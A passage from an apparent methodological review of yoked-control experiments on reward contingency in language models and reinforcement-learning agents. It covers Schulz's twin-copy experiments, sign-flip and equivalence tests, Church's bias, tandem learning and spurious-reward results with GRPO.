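| Yoked minus reference | 8 checkpoints | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 |

The advantage appeared again on the further checkpoints and on Qwen3-1.7B, a model about three times the size, but it varied by target. On the further checkpoints, it was only 0.61 points (interval −0.52 to 1.82) when the target was the reverse of the rewarded rule. Every copy had kept practising that sequence in the rehearsal game, which may have left less room for a difference.

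If training on uncontrollable reward had damaged the yoked copies, they should have learned more slowly than the reference copies, which had no reward learning. They learned about as fast, and the contingent copies learned much faster than both. In the dog experiment, by contrast, the yoked animals did worse than those that had received no shocks. Training on uncontrollable reward may still have harmed the yoked copies slightly, because they also learned to avoid the cost, and that benefit could have hidden a small amount of harm.

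The clones gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, while the contingent copies whose answers they had imitated gained 3.81. Practising the same answers therefore reproduced about 88 per cent of the benefit. The contingent copies may have learned faster mainly because they had spent the previous stage repeating one answer.

### Fixing the answers in advance

Experiment 2 trained both twins on the same scripted answers, so that they no longer differed in what they practiced. Each update included two plays of the target answers, B then A, and two rewards. The contingent twin received its rewards after those plays, while the other twin received them at random.

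The number of target plays had to equal the number of rewards. With two of each, the contingent copy could be rewarded after every B then A, and at no other time, and still receive the same amount of reward as its twin in every update. If the number of target plays had varied from batch to batch, the number of rewards would have varied too.

A fixed schedule also makes independence easy to check before training, and Schulz did this for every noncontingent copy. Over 64 updates, the contingent copy gets all 128 of its rewards on target plays. A random schedule should put about 32 of the noncontingent copy's rewards on target plays, and between 23 and 41 about 95 per cent of the time. The noncontingent copy's two rewards would both fall on target plays by chance in only about two of the 64 updates, so the two copies rarely received the same training signal.

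For the test, Schulz built a game with three answer options, three answers in a row and a new prompt format. The copies learned it by supervised training. The probability of a fully correct answer rose by 8.67 percentage points more in the contingent copies than in their twins (95 per cent interval, 7.71 to 9.45). The difference was positive in all 16 pairs.

The effects of 8.67 and 4.02 are not directly comparable, because the first experiment measured expected net reward over 32 updates of reward learning and the second measured probability over the first eight updates of supervised learning. Schulz chose the shorter window before generating any of Experiment 2's training, so the choice could not have depended on the result.

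The two experiments make it hard to attribute the whole advantage to different practice. But Schulz leaves open whether the rewards have to follow the answers or whether any training that steadily pushes in one direction would work. In Experiment 2, the contingent copy's updates always favoured B then A, while its twin's updates favoured a different random pair of plays each time. A steady push may be enough, since the clones had one without any rewards and gained nearly as much as the contingent copies. But the cost gave the yoked copies in Experiment 1 a steady but weaker push away from B, and they gained little.

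### Choosing a fair measure of change

Subtracting each copy's starting score does not fully remove the effect of a head start, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is closer to 50 per cent. Suppose one copy starts at 5 per cent and another at 8 per cent, and training raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 for both. The first gains 7.5 percentage points and the second gains 11.1, a 3.6-point difference that comes only from their starting scores.

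This matters for Experiment 2, where the contingent copies started the test 2.92 points ahead. Schulz acknowledges that the higher start could have affected how fast the probability rose, so it may account for some of the 8.67 points.

For Experiment 1, Schulz separated the two influences with a linear approximation of each copy. It used the copy's starting answers and its Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. With each copy's own Jacobian, the approximation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points across the four targets, close to the observed 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz used the starting checkpoint's Jacobian for both twins, so that they differed only in their starting answers, the predicted advantages fell to between −1.44 and 0.38. Most of the difference therefore came from how a training step moved the answers. The agreement is more convincing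 because Schulz saved the main forecasts before training the copies on the test game.

Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, encountered a more extreme version of the measurement problem while tracking how neural networks separate classes of images during training. The first measure had units of length and grew as the network's internal features spread out. Out of 12,375 paired tests, 5,633 were significant, and every significant change in the first epoch, or pass through the data, was in the wrong direction. A measure without units gave 2,707 significant changes, in the right direction. Pairing two agents does not make a comparison valid if the measure means something different for each of them.

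### Counting pairs and checkpoints

Experiment 1 has a sample size of eight, one for each pair of twins. The twins in a pair share a starting checkpoint and a stream of reward draws, so each pair contributes one number, its average difference in gain. The 512 plays and eight test runs from each copy don't increase the sample size.

In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) use mice to explain the mistake, which they call pseudoreplication. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each gives ten measurements, but they reveal almost nothing about sex differences because there is only one animal of each sex. Their rule of thumb is that "sample size is where you randomise". They surveyed 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, and found that 46 per cent made this mistake and only 22 per cent clearly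 avoided it.

The right unit also depends on how general the claim is. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish findings about one trained model from findings about the training procedure. To support findings about the procedure, they trained BERT, a widely used language model, from scratch 25 times with different random starting weights and data orders. They recommend pairing each altered model with an unaltered one from the same checkpoint and repeating this across many checkpoints.

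The first eight pairs in Schulz's study all came from one checkpoint, so they could have reflected a peculiarity of that checkpoint. The follow-up used three pairs from each of eight new checkpoints. Pairs from the same checkpoint may resemble each other, so Schulz averaged the three from each checkpoint and counted eight observations rather than 24.

Even these eight are less independent than the 25 BERTs, because they all began with the same base model. Each came from its own short run of 128 supervised updates, so they do show that the result doesn't depend on one such run. The only evidence that it extends to other models comes from the four checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B, which belongs to the same family.

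Sellam and colleagues also account for the limited number of test examples by resampling both models and examples when they estimate uncertainty. Schulz could skip resampling examples because the test measured answer probabilities directly on a fixed prompt. A study of goals would usually need this step, since its results would depend on which probe episodes the experimenter happened to include.

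### The sign-flip test

If contingency had no effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The sign-flip test, which Ronald Fisher proposed for paired data, therefore keeps the size of each difference, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total. *Multiple testing* (2026) illustrates the test with the heights of paired maize plants and notes that it requires fewer assumptions than a t-test, which treats the differences as normally distributed.

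Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. When all eight differences are positive, only two combinations are as extreme, all plus and all minus, so

p = 2/256 = 0.0078.

This is the smallest p-value that eight pairs can produce. It would be the same whether the contingent copies led by 4 points or by 0.04, as long as they led in every pair, so the p-value has to appear alongside the effect size. With 16 pairs all in the same direction, as in Experiment 2, the p-value is 2/65,536, or about 0.00003.

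By the same arithmetic, an experimenter needs at least six pairs to get a two-sided p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. With five pairs, the lowest possible value is 2/32, or 0.063. With six, it is 2/64, or 0.031, and reaching it requires all six differences to have the same sign. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a study of repeating data in language-model training, used six pairs of runs and an exact test over all 64 sign patterns for one of its main comparisons. Schulz had only four checkpoints of the larger model, so the p-value could not have gone below 2/16, or 0.125, and the evidence there rests on the interval, which assumes roughly normal differences.

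Counting the wrong unit makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. For example, treating Schulz's 24 follow-up pairs as independent would lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.0078 to about 0.0000001, even though no checkpoints had been added.

### When no difference is the claim

Comparing yoked and reference agents raises a different statistical problem, because the experimenter often hopes to find no difference. If the two behave alike, the reward stream did little on its own. But a nonsignificant result does not establish that they behave alike, since a small or noisy experiment could miss a real difference.

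*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. The researcher first decides which differences would be too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger positive difference and one to rule out a larger negative one. In practice, the 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the chosen bounds. In one of the paper's examples, the heart rates of two groups do not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data are too noisy to rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute, so the result is inconclusive.

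Schulz's yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to 1.50. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant at the usual level. The data would establish equivalence with bounds of plus or minus 2 points, but not with bounds of plus or minus 1. Schulz set no such bounds, so "about as fast" is a fair description but not the result of an equivalence test.

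The evidence better supports the narrower claim that lack of control did little harm. The interval allows for a deficit of at most 0.22 points, far too small to explain the 3.24-point gap between contingent and yoked copies on those checkpoints. Intervals from only eight observations can be too narrow, but this one would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

The experimenter needs to set the bounds before anyone sees the results. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases them on the smallest effect of interest. In the grid-world with the key in the corner, an experimenter might decide that a difference of less than 5 percentage points in visits to the empty corner is too small to matter. If the yoked agents then visited it 2 percentage points more often than the reference agents, with a 90 per cent interval from −6 to 10, the experimenter would need more pairs before calling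 the two alike.

### From button games to real training

Schulz's study is useful for research on proxy goals mostly because of its method. It is a single-author preprint that tested two small models on artificial games and trained only part of each network. It measured how quickly the copies learned a later task and did not investigate what goal, if any, they had acquired. The copies that answered B then A may have been following a rule about letters or about the order of the turns, and the design cannot distinguish between such possibilities.

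Schulz suggests applying that method to real post-training, where rewards often depend only loosely on a model's answers. A model acting as judge may score the same answer differently on two readings, a software test may fail for reasons unrelated to the code, and a user's rating may reflect the user's mood. The hypothesis is that training speeds up later learning less when rewards depend less on the answers. To test this, Schulz proposes training several models, randomly reassigning the rewards for a larger share of the prompts in each successive one, then measuring how fast each model learns something new.

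The experimenter can shuffle rewards among responses to the same prompt, and do this for only a share of the prompts. The amount of reward then stays the same, while average contingency falls in proportion to that share. If contingency starts at 0.8, shuffling a quarter of the prompts would reduce the average to 0.6, and shuffling half would reduce it to 0.4. A steady decline in later learning across these levels would be less likely to be due to chance than a single difference between two extremes. Probe episodes would also show whether a suspected proxy behaviour weakens as contingency falls.

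However, models with more randomised rewards would probably improve more slowly during the run and so practise different answers. As in Experiment 1, this difference in practice could cause a decline. Training every model on the same prewritten responses would remove the difference, but that would no longer be ordinary reinforcement learning.

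## Errors that arise because the paired agents differ

Yoking gives two agents the same rewards, but only the contingent agent's behaviour determines when those rewards come. If the agents differ, the rewards may suit the contingent agent better than its partner, and the two can then behave differently even if neither has learned anything. The psychologist Russell Church raised this objection to yoked animal experiments in 1964. He argued that random differences between animals can bias the comparison in one direction, although most experimenters would expect them to cancel out.

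### Church's objection

A hypothetical experiment shows how this happens. Each rat starts a session with two free food pellets. Half the rats are excitable, and every pellet makes them press a lever once. The other half are calm and never press. In the contingent role, each press brings another pellet with probability 0.8. An excitable rat's two free pellets therefore lead to an average of 1.6 more, which lead to 1.28 more, and so on, for an average total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. A calm rat gets only its two free pellets. Each yoked rat gets a pellet whenever its contingent partner does, and its own presses have no effect.

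If the experimenter pairs the rats at random, four kinds of pair are equally common:

| Contingent rat | Yoked rat | Pellets for each rat | Presses by contingent rat | Presses by yoked rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | Excitable | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Excitable | Calm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Calm | Excitable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Calm | Calm | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The contingent rats press five times on average and the yoked rats three times, but no rat has learned anything. Each one still reacts to a pellet exactly as it did at the start. An experimenter could easily mistake the difference in presses for evidence that the contingent rats had learned that pressing brings food.

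Let *s* be 1 for an excitable rat and 0 for a calm one, and let *N* be the number of pellets, so that a rat presses *s* × *N* times. A contingent rat's own excitability brings it more pellets, so *s* and *N* rise together. A yoked rat's pellets depend on a different rat's excitability. This gives:

contingent average = E[s × N] = 5

yoked average = E[s] × E[N] = 0.5 × 6 = 3

difference = Cov(s, N) = 2

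A larger experiment would not help. With a thousand pairs, the experimenter would only measure the spurious difference of 2 more precisely.

Random assignment is still valid here, because the working lever did cause the extra presses. It did so by giving more food to the rats that food excites, so the experimenter would be wrong to attribute the difference to learning.

A similar bias appears when subjects differ in how much of an outcome they need. *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) describes a 1961 experiment in which people could avoid a puff of air to the eye by blinking after a signal. Each had a yoked partner who got a puff on the same trials, whether or not the partner blinked. The people who could avoid the puff ended up blinking more often than their partners.

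Suppose half the subjects keep blinking if a puff comes on one trial in ten, and the other half need puffs on three trials in ten. Subjects in the contingent role get about as many puffs as they need, because they get one whenever they fail to blink. But a yoked subject who needs three may have a partner who needs only one, and will then tend to stop blinking. In the opposite pairing, the yoked subject gets more puffs than it needs, but the extra puffs don't make it blink more. A quarter of random pairs would therefore favour the contingent subject, and none would favour the yoked one.

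### Remedies in animal experiments

Cormier tested Church's argument on 228 rabbits, using four variations of the yoked design. The pellet example helps show what each can do.

Before yoking the animals, experimenters can pair those that respond similarly. If every excitable rat had an excitable partner and every calm rat a calm one, both groups would average five presses. With imperfect matching, the bias is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the partners' excitability. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore remove only half of the bias.

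Another is multiple yoking, in which several yoked animals receive the outcomes of one contingent animal. This gives a better estimate of how yoked animals respond to a given stream of outcomes, but their average would still be three presses. The experimenter would have to check which yoked animals resembled the contingent one.

In reciprocal yoking, both animals in a pair take a turn in each role. This would not cancel the differences between them, as the average would still be five presses in the contingent role and three in the yoked role. It is more useful to compare pairs. When two similar rats swap roles, the contingent role has no advantage. When an excitable rat swaps with a calm one, the contingent rat presses ten more times in one arrangement and two fewer in the other, for an average advantage of four. An advantage that appears only in mismatched pairs would point to Church's bias.

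The last option, self-yoking, replays an animal's own earlier outcomes to it. This removes the bias if the animal's excitability stays constant, but the animal still remembers the first session during the second, so practice may affect the result.

Cormier concluded that bias explained the difference between avoidance and yoked rabbits, and suggested that it might explain similar differences in other research. This is reasonable but needs separate evidence in each case, because a rabbit's blink is close to a reflex and the contingency may have added little to it. Church argued that no modification of the yoked design could fix its flaws. Wasserman (1988) later discussed the issue in a commentary, *Response bias in the yoked control procedure*.

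### The executive monkeys

The bias in the pellet example arises even when the experimenter assigns roles at random. Choosing the contingent subjects by how they behave can make the bias much larger. If all the contingent rats were excitable and all the yoked rats were calm, the contingent rats would average ten presses and the yoked rats zero.

Joseph Brady's 1958 "executive monkey" study is a well-known case. Two monkeys sat in restraining chairs and received a shock every 20 seconds unless one of them, the executive, pressed its lever during that interval. The other monkey received the same shocks, but its lever did nothing. The schedule alternated six hours on with six hours off. Executive monkeys developed ulcers and some died, while their yoked partners stayed healthy. This suggested that control was harmful, but Seligman and Maier later found the opposite in dogs.

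Critics pointed out that the experimenters had given the executive role to monkeys that pressed the lever more readily in a preliminary test, instead of assigning roles at random. Those monkeys might have been more prone to ulcers in either role, so the study could not show that control caused the ulcers.

Experimenters can easily make the same mistake with reinforcement-learning agents. An experimenter might train several contingent agents, discard those that fail to learn, and yoke new copies to the rest. The remaining contingent agents would then have benefited from luck during training, but the yoked copies would not have been selected in this way. Discarding whole pairs when the contingent agent fails doesn't solve this, because the experimenter is still choosing pairs by one member's performance. It is safer to keep every pair in the main analysis and separately report results for the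 pairs whose contingent agent learned.

### How far identical copies help

Schulz argues that using identical copies of a model removes Church's bias, since the random draws that later separate the copies don't systematically favour either one. This argument holds for any differences before training, but Church's objection also covers variation within the same animal over time, and copies can vary in this way too.

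The reason is easier to see if identical copies of a program replace the rats and a coin toss decides whether each copy is excitable in a given session. The contingent copies will again average five presses and the yoked copies three. Neither copy is more likely to be excitable, but only the contingent copy's coin toss affects how many pellets the pair receives.

An ordinary policy-gradient agent has no direct equivalent of excitability, because a reward changes the network's weights without prompting an immediate action. The pellet example applies more closely to agents that observe their rewards, such as a language model that reads its latest score in the prompt. A high score might make the model write longer answers. If longer answers also earned higher scores, the contingent copy would get a self-reinforcing run of high scores that its yoked partner could not produce.

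For agents that don't observe their rewards, the mismatch affects learning through the updates. A yoked copy drifts less once its partner succeeds more consistently, so how much it drifts depends on how quickly the partner learns.

As a rough example, suppose two contingent agents each move from a reward rate of 0.5 to 0.86 during a run of 100 updates, one after 20 updates and the other after 80. The reward variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.12 when each agent learns, so its sum over the run is 14.6 for the fast learner and 22.4 for the slow one. If their yoked partners keep pressing both buttons about equally, the slow learner's partner will typically drift about 24 per cent further than the fast learner's.

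Drift of this kind does not change the log-odds on average, but it can change the average probability. If yoked copies all start by pressing A 88 per cent of the time, and drift spreads their log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, they will press A about 84 per cent of the time on average, because a probability of 88 per cent has more room to fall than to rise. An experimenter might attribute the decline to lack of control, but its size depends partly on how quickly the contingent agents learned.

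The two copies need separate random draws for their actions, so their policies will diverge, as they did in Schulz's first experiment. If both copies had the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, they would choose the same first action, receive the same reward, make the same update and continue identically for the rest of training. This would defeat the purpose of the control, because the yoked copy's rewards would follow its own actions exactly as its partner's did.

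Schulz's later experiment with scripted answers avoids this version of Church's bias because Schulz fixed the rewards before training, so neither copy's progress could affect them.

### Checking whether the reward stream matters

An experimenter who needs the agents to act freely can check whether the particular reward stream affects the result. The simplest way is to replay each contingent agent's rewards to several yoked copies, each with its own random draws, and test whether copies that share a stream behave more alike than copies with different streams. If they do, some feature of the stream is influencing them. With ten contingent agents and five yoked copies for each, the experiment still has ten independent units, because each set of five copies depends on the same contingent agent.

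Reward streams from unrelated runs can reveal programming errors, such as an accidentally shared seed. If two copies start from the same checkpoint and make separate random choices, a yoked copy should behave about the same whether its rewards come from its own partner or from another contingent agent. A consistent difference would suggest such an error. Streams from agents trained on a different task, but with similar reward rates, would show whether the result depends on how agents learn the task being studied.

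To test the effect of the learning curve, the experimenter can give some yoked copies the recorded batches in reverse order, so that rewards start out frequent and become less so. If these copies end up behaving like the others, the upward trend in reward probably has little effect. The experimenter can also plot each yoked copy's behaviour against the number of updates its partner needed to learn. A clear relationship would indicate that the partner's learning speed matters.

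Swapping roles is useful when the agents come from different checkpoints, but with identical copies it changes only the random draws. The experimenter trains a contingent agent from checkpoint X with a yoked agent from checkpoint Y, then repeats the comparison with the checkpoints reversed. The experiment should also include pairs made from the same checkpoint. If the contingent agent has an advantage only when the checkpoints differ, the rewards probably fit one checkpoint better than the other.

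### When only one agent is consistently denied reward

Even agents that start out identical and stay similar can receive different treatment in a yoked experiment. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) examines in detail an example from research on rewarding animals for varied behaviour.

In experiments by Page and Neuringer, pigeons pecked two keys in sequences of eight. Under one rule, a pigeon earned food only if its latest sequence differed from each of the previous five. In the yoked condition, pigeons received food according to an earlier record of rewards, whatever sequence they pecked. Pigeons varied their sequences much more when food depended on it. Page and Neuringer concluded that variability itself can be reinforced, just as the speed or force of a response can.

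Nergaard and Holth accept that the yoked condition rules out some other explanations. Irregular and delayed rewards can make behaviour more variable, but the yoked pigeons experience these too. The condition does not rule out an effect of extinction, which means withholding reward from a response that used to earn it. Extinction also makes behaviour more variable, at least at first.

When variation is required, a sequence that has just earned food will not earn it again until the pigeon has produced enough other sequences. Each successful sequence therefore undergoes extinction, while others become more likely to earn food. A yoked pigeon can repeat the same sequence indefinitely and still receive food occasionally. The two conditions therefore differ both in whether food depends on variation and in whether particular responses consistently go unrewarded. Nergaard and Holth argue that the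 second difference may explain the varied behaviour without direct reinforcement of variability.

The two-button agent shows that this explanation can work in principle. Suppose the agent earns a reward only when it presses a different button from last time, but it has no memory of its previous press. If it presses A with probability *p*, A earns a reward with probability 1 − *p*, and B earns one with probability *p*. If the algorithm credits each press only with its own reward, the expected gradient on the logit is:

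p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) − p] = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is negative when *p* is above 0.5 and positive when it is below. An agent that starts out pressing A 90 per cent of the time has an expected gradient of −0.072, so training moves it towards an even split, where it switches buttons on half its presses. A yoked agent has an expected gradient of zero, and if it keeps its original policy it will switch on only 18 per cent of presses. This difference could be mistaken for evidence that the contingent agent learned to seek variety, even though that agent doesn't remember its last press and so cannot tell whether it is varying its behaviour.

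Other findings about pigeons and rats suggest that variability differs from behaviours that reward strengthens directly. Putting more time between a response and its reward normally makes learning harder. But in one experiment described by Nergaard and Holth, pigeons that had to produce four-peck sequences different from their previous two succeeded less than 32 per cent of the time when they could peck freely, and about 75 per cent of the time when the experimenter imposed a two-second pause after each peck. Delaying reward also left varied sequences largely unaffected, while it disrupted repeated ones.

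Neuringer has a different explanation for these results. If animals have an internal process for generating random behaviour, remembering earlier responses could interfere with it, and pauses would help by weakening that memory. The yoked comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict more variation in the contingent group.

A better control would also have to deny reward for particular responses. For example, an experimenter could record which sequences were ineligible for reward at each point in the contingent agent's training, then apply the same list to the control. The control would have similar periods of extinction, but these would not depend on its own recent responses. Its total reward might differ from the contingent agent's, so the experimenter would need to check that the totals match or adjust the reward rate separately.

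### Learning from another agent's experience

Two agents can also become mismatched even when they share observations and actions as well as rewards. In a set-up they called tandem reinforcement learning, Ostrovski and colleagues trained passive agents on their partners' Atari play, and the passive agents generally failed to learn the same games.

The idea comes from an experiment that Held and Hein published in 1963. One kitten moved around while an apparatus carried a second kitten along a corresponding path, so both had similar visual experiences. Only the kitten that moved itself developed adequate vision.

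In the machine version, both agents used networks to estimate the future reward for each action, and they usually chose the action with the highest estimate. The networks had the same structure but different initial weights. They trained on the same batches of data in the same order, for up to 200 million steps on each of 57 Atari games.

After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75 per cent of game states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew as training continued.

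A simple example shows how the errors can persist. Suppose moving right is worth 1.0 and moving left is worth 0.8, but the passive network estimates that moving left is worth 1.1. If the passive agent controlled the game, it would move left, receive less reward than expected and lower its estimate. But the active agent already prefers to move right, so the data contain few moves to the left. The passive agent therefore has little data with which to correct its estimate, and when it is tested, it moves left whenever it can.

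Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the learning algorithm made the errors worse by using its own value estimates as training targets. They trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets instead, which greatly reduced the overestimates but only slightly improved performance. The more important causes appeared to be the limited range of actions in the data and the network's poor value estimates for actions that rarely appeared there.

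Several results support this explanation. Passive agents did better when the active agent took more random actions, and worse when they trained more times on the same data. They also did well when they shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network, which limited how much the two agents' guesses could differ.

The forked experiment was an even stricter test. Ostrovski and colleagues froze each trained agent and gave its weights to a passive copy, which then learned from recordings of the frozen agent's play. The copy got worse even though it began by learning from play just like its own. In one version, it learned only to predict the total rewards that the recorded actions had produced. Its predictions became accurate on those recordings, but its play still collapsed because it misjudged other actions.

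The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions. It disappeared when the agent trained on an equal mixture of its own data and its partner's.

A standard yoked agent chooses its own actions, but in an experiment that reassigns rewards among scripted actions, both agents would have the handicap of learning from actions they did not choose. If they used an algorithm that estimates action values, both might fail to learn good behaviour, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that contingency had no effect. A sensible first check is whether an agent can learn from the script when its rewards are informative.

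*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in agents that learn to simulate their environment. The agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a model of the environment and then improves the policy using imagined experience. The problem arose even though this method lets an agent practise actions that are missing from the recorded data.

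One study compared three agents across 31 robotics and game tasks. An active agent collected its own data, while a tandem agent learned from the same batches in the same order. A passive agent had all of the active agent's data from the start. The tandem and passive agents generally did worse than the active agent, especially the tandem agent. In some tasks, however, the passive agent learned faster because it could use examples of successful behaviour immediately.

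In a simple maze, the active agent followed paths that were common in its training data. The median location on its final path had 650 recorded visits, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The other two agents had drifted into places where their models made poor predictions, and those predictions led to more bad choices.

Chen and colleagues then gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's environment model at every stage of training. Its performance still suffered, slightly in some tasks and substantially in others. The difference in the agents' policies was therefore enough to cause problems even when their models were identical. In another test, small changes to the tandem agent's initial weights also reduced its performance, so two agents that start out almost the same can still become poorly matched during training.

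As in the Atari experiments, a little self-generated data helped a great deal. Passive agents largely recovered when they could add 10 per cent self-generated data. A method that let them collect data only when their models made unusually large errors needed an average of just 5.67 per cent.

### Using yoking to identify a learning algorithm

In the experiments so far, differences between the paired agents make the result harder to interpret, but Baum and colleagues (2022) used such differences to investigate how an animal learns. As Schulz explains, they made a candidate learning algorithm go through the same actions, observations and rewards as a target agent. The experimenter can then compare how well different algorithms account for the target's behaviour.

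When an algorithm acts freely, the simulated bird's later behaviour may differ from a real bird's even if both learn in exactly the same way. For example, the real bird might happen to pull the correct latch on its first attempt while the simulated bird pushes the wrong one. Giving the simulation the real bird's experience removes the effect of those early choices.

Baum and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task where they knew the true algorithm. The method identified that algorithm more reliably than unconstrained simulations did, and its results varied less. They then applied it to Goffin's cockatoos solving a physical puzzle.

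In Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments, the active and passive agents used the same algorithm on the same data, yet they usually came to prefer different actions. So when agents use deep networks, a mismatch between a candidate and its target doesn't prove that they learn by different rules. An experimenter could estimate how much mismatch to expect by first yoking together several copies of a known algorithm with different initial weights.

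## Errors that arise because uninformative reward still changes behaviour

A yoked agent's behaviour changes during training even though its rewards carry no information about its actions, so its behaviour afterwards is not a reliable measure of where the contingent agent started. Uninformative reward makes individual copies of the agent drift apart, and it can also push every copy in the same direction, which shifts their average behaviour.

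### Accidental reinforcement

A simple value-learner shows how identical copies of an agent can diverge. The agent keeps an estimated value for each of two buttons, starting at zero. It presses the button with the higher value and chooses at random when the values are equal. After each press, it moves that button's value a tenth of the way towards the reward received. Each press earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whichever button the agent chooses.

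| Press | Button | Reward | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0 | 0.173 |

The first two presses change nothing, because the values are already zero. The third gives B a positive value, and the agent never presses A again. Later failures each shrink B's value by a tenth but never to zero, so the agent would keep pressing B even if the rewards stopped.

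About half the copies will settle on A and half on B, so the average share of presses on each button stays at 50 per cent. But an experimenter who ran only one yoked agent would see it press the same button every time and might conclude that the rewards favoured that button.

This outcome depends on the starting values and on the lack of exploration. If both values started at 1, an unrewarded press would make the agent switch to the other button. Occasional random presses would also let it discover that A is as rewarding as B, though its preference might keep switching as the estimates fluctuated.

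The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a similar process in pigeons in 1948. A feeder gave eight hungry birds food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six developed distinctive habits, such as turning anticlockwise or thrusting their heads into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner called this "superstition". He proposed that when food happened to arrive during a movement, the bird repeated the movement, which made further coincidences more likely.

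John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag disputed this in 1971, after repeating the experiment with much more detailed records. Accidental pairings should have led different birds to different habits, but most of their pigeons ended up pecking in the seconds before food arrived, whether or not the food depended on it. The more varied movements came mainly just after a delivery, so food rarely followed them closely. Staddon and Simmelhag argued that regular feeding brings out behaviour that pigeons already tend to produce around food.

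The same comparison is useful for artificial agents. If yoked copies of one checkpoint settle on different habits, accidental reinforcement is a plausible cause. If nearly all of them change in the same direction, the cause is more likely something they share, such as their starting weights, learning algorithm or prompt.

### Random rewards and mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a large change that occurred under both informative and uninformative reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model's accuracy was 49.4 per cent before training. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

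The probability of reward made little difference to final accuracy. Shao and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in every case, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 prompts in a batch would have had any rewarded responses. With no rewards, the model didn't change.

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, improved very little with random rewards, and some got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty answer-checking programs, also describes studies in which uninformative reward had no benefit. It measures a checker's quality as the chance that the checker rewards a correct answer minus the chance that it rewards a wrong one. This is ΔP, the measure of contingency, applied to correctness. In one study of code generation, models learned nothing when ΔP was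 zero. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, but it learned nothing when half of them were.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6 per cent of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had not changed, this increase alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

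A test that involved no training supports the idea that code helped. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4 per cent. OLMo2-7B-SFT, by contrast, already used code in 98 per cent of its answers and was right less often with code than without it, so strengthening that tendency would not have helped.

The model's code use rose early in training both with rewards for correct answers and with random rewards, so it did not need rewards for correct answers to acquire the preference for code. A researcher who looked only at the correct-reward run might have concluded that it did. The two runs differed later, when code use fell under correct rewards as the model got better at reasoning in words.

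### How clipping could strengthen existing habits

GRPO's group normalisation rules out the explanation that random rewards mostly reinforce correct answers because a good model mostly gives correct answers. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct and a coin happens to reward eight of the 16. Each rewarded response gets an advantage of +1 and each unrewarded response gets −1. On average, six of the correct responses get +1 and six get −1, so their advantages cancel out.

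Shao and colleagues instead suspected clipping. In their set-up, the model wrote 1,024 responses at a time and the training program used them for eight updates. Clipping works on each token, which is a word or part of a word:

1. The program records the token's probability when the model wrote it.
2. At each update, the program divides the token's current probability by the recorded one. This ratio is 1 at the first update and changes as the model does.
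3. If the ratio is above 1.2, the program ignores pushes that would make the token more likely. If it is below 0.8, the program ignores pushes that would make the token less likely.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above that range and the downward pushes below it. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can raise this token's probability but never lower it. Over many batches, this could make the model's most likely outputs even more likely.

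This argument applies to one token at a time, but the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one. In the two-button task, if the agent starts a batch pressing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, clipping limits B to between 0.08 and 0.12, which also limits A to between 0.88 and 0.92. In log-odds, A can rise by 0.25 but fall by only 0.20. Clipping therefore leaves the likelier button slightly more room to rise than to fall, but the asymmetry is much smaller than the example with 0.85 suggests.

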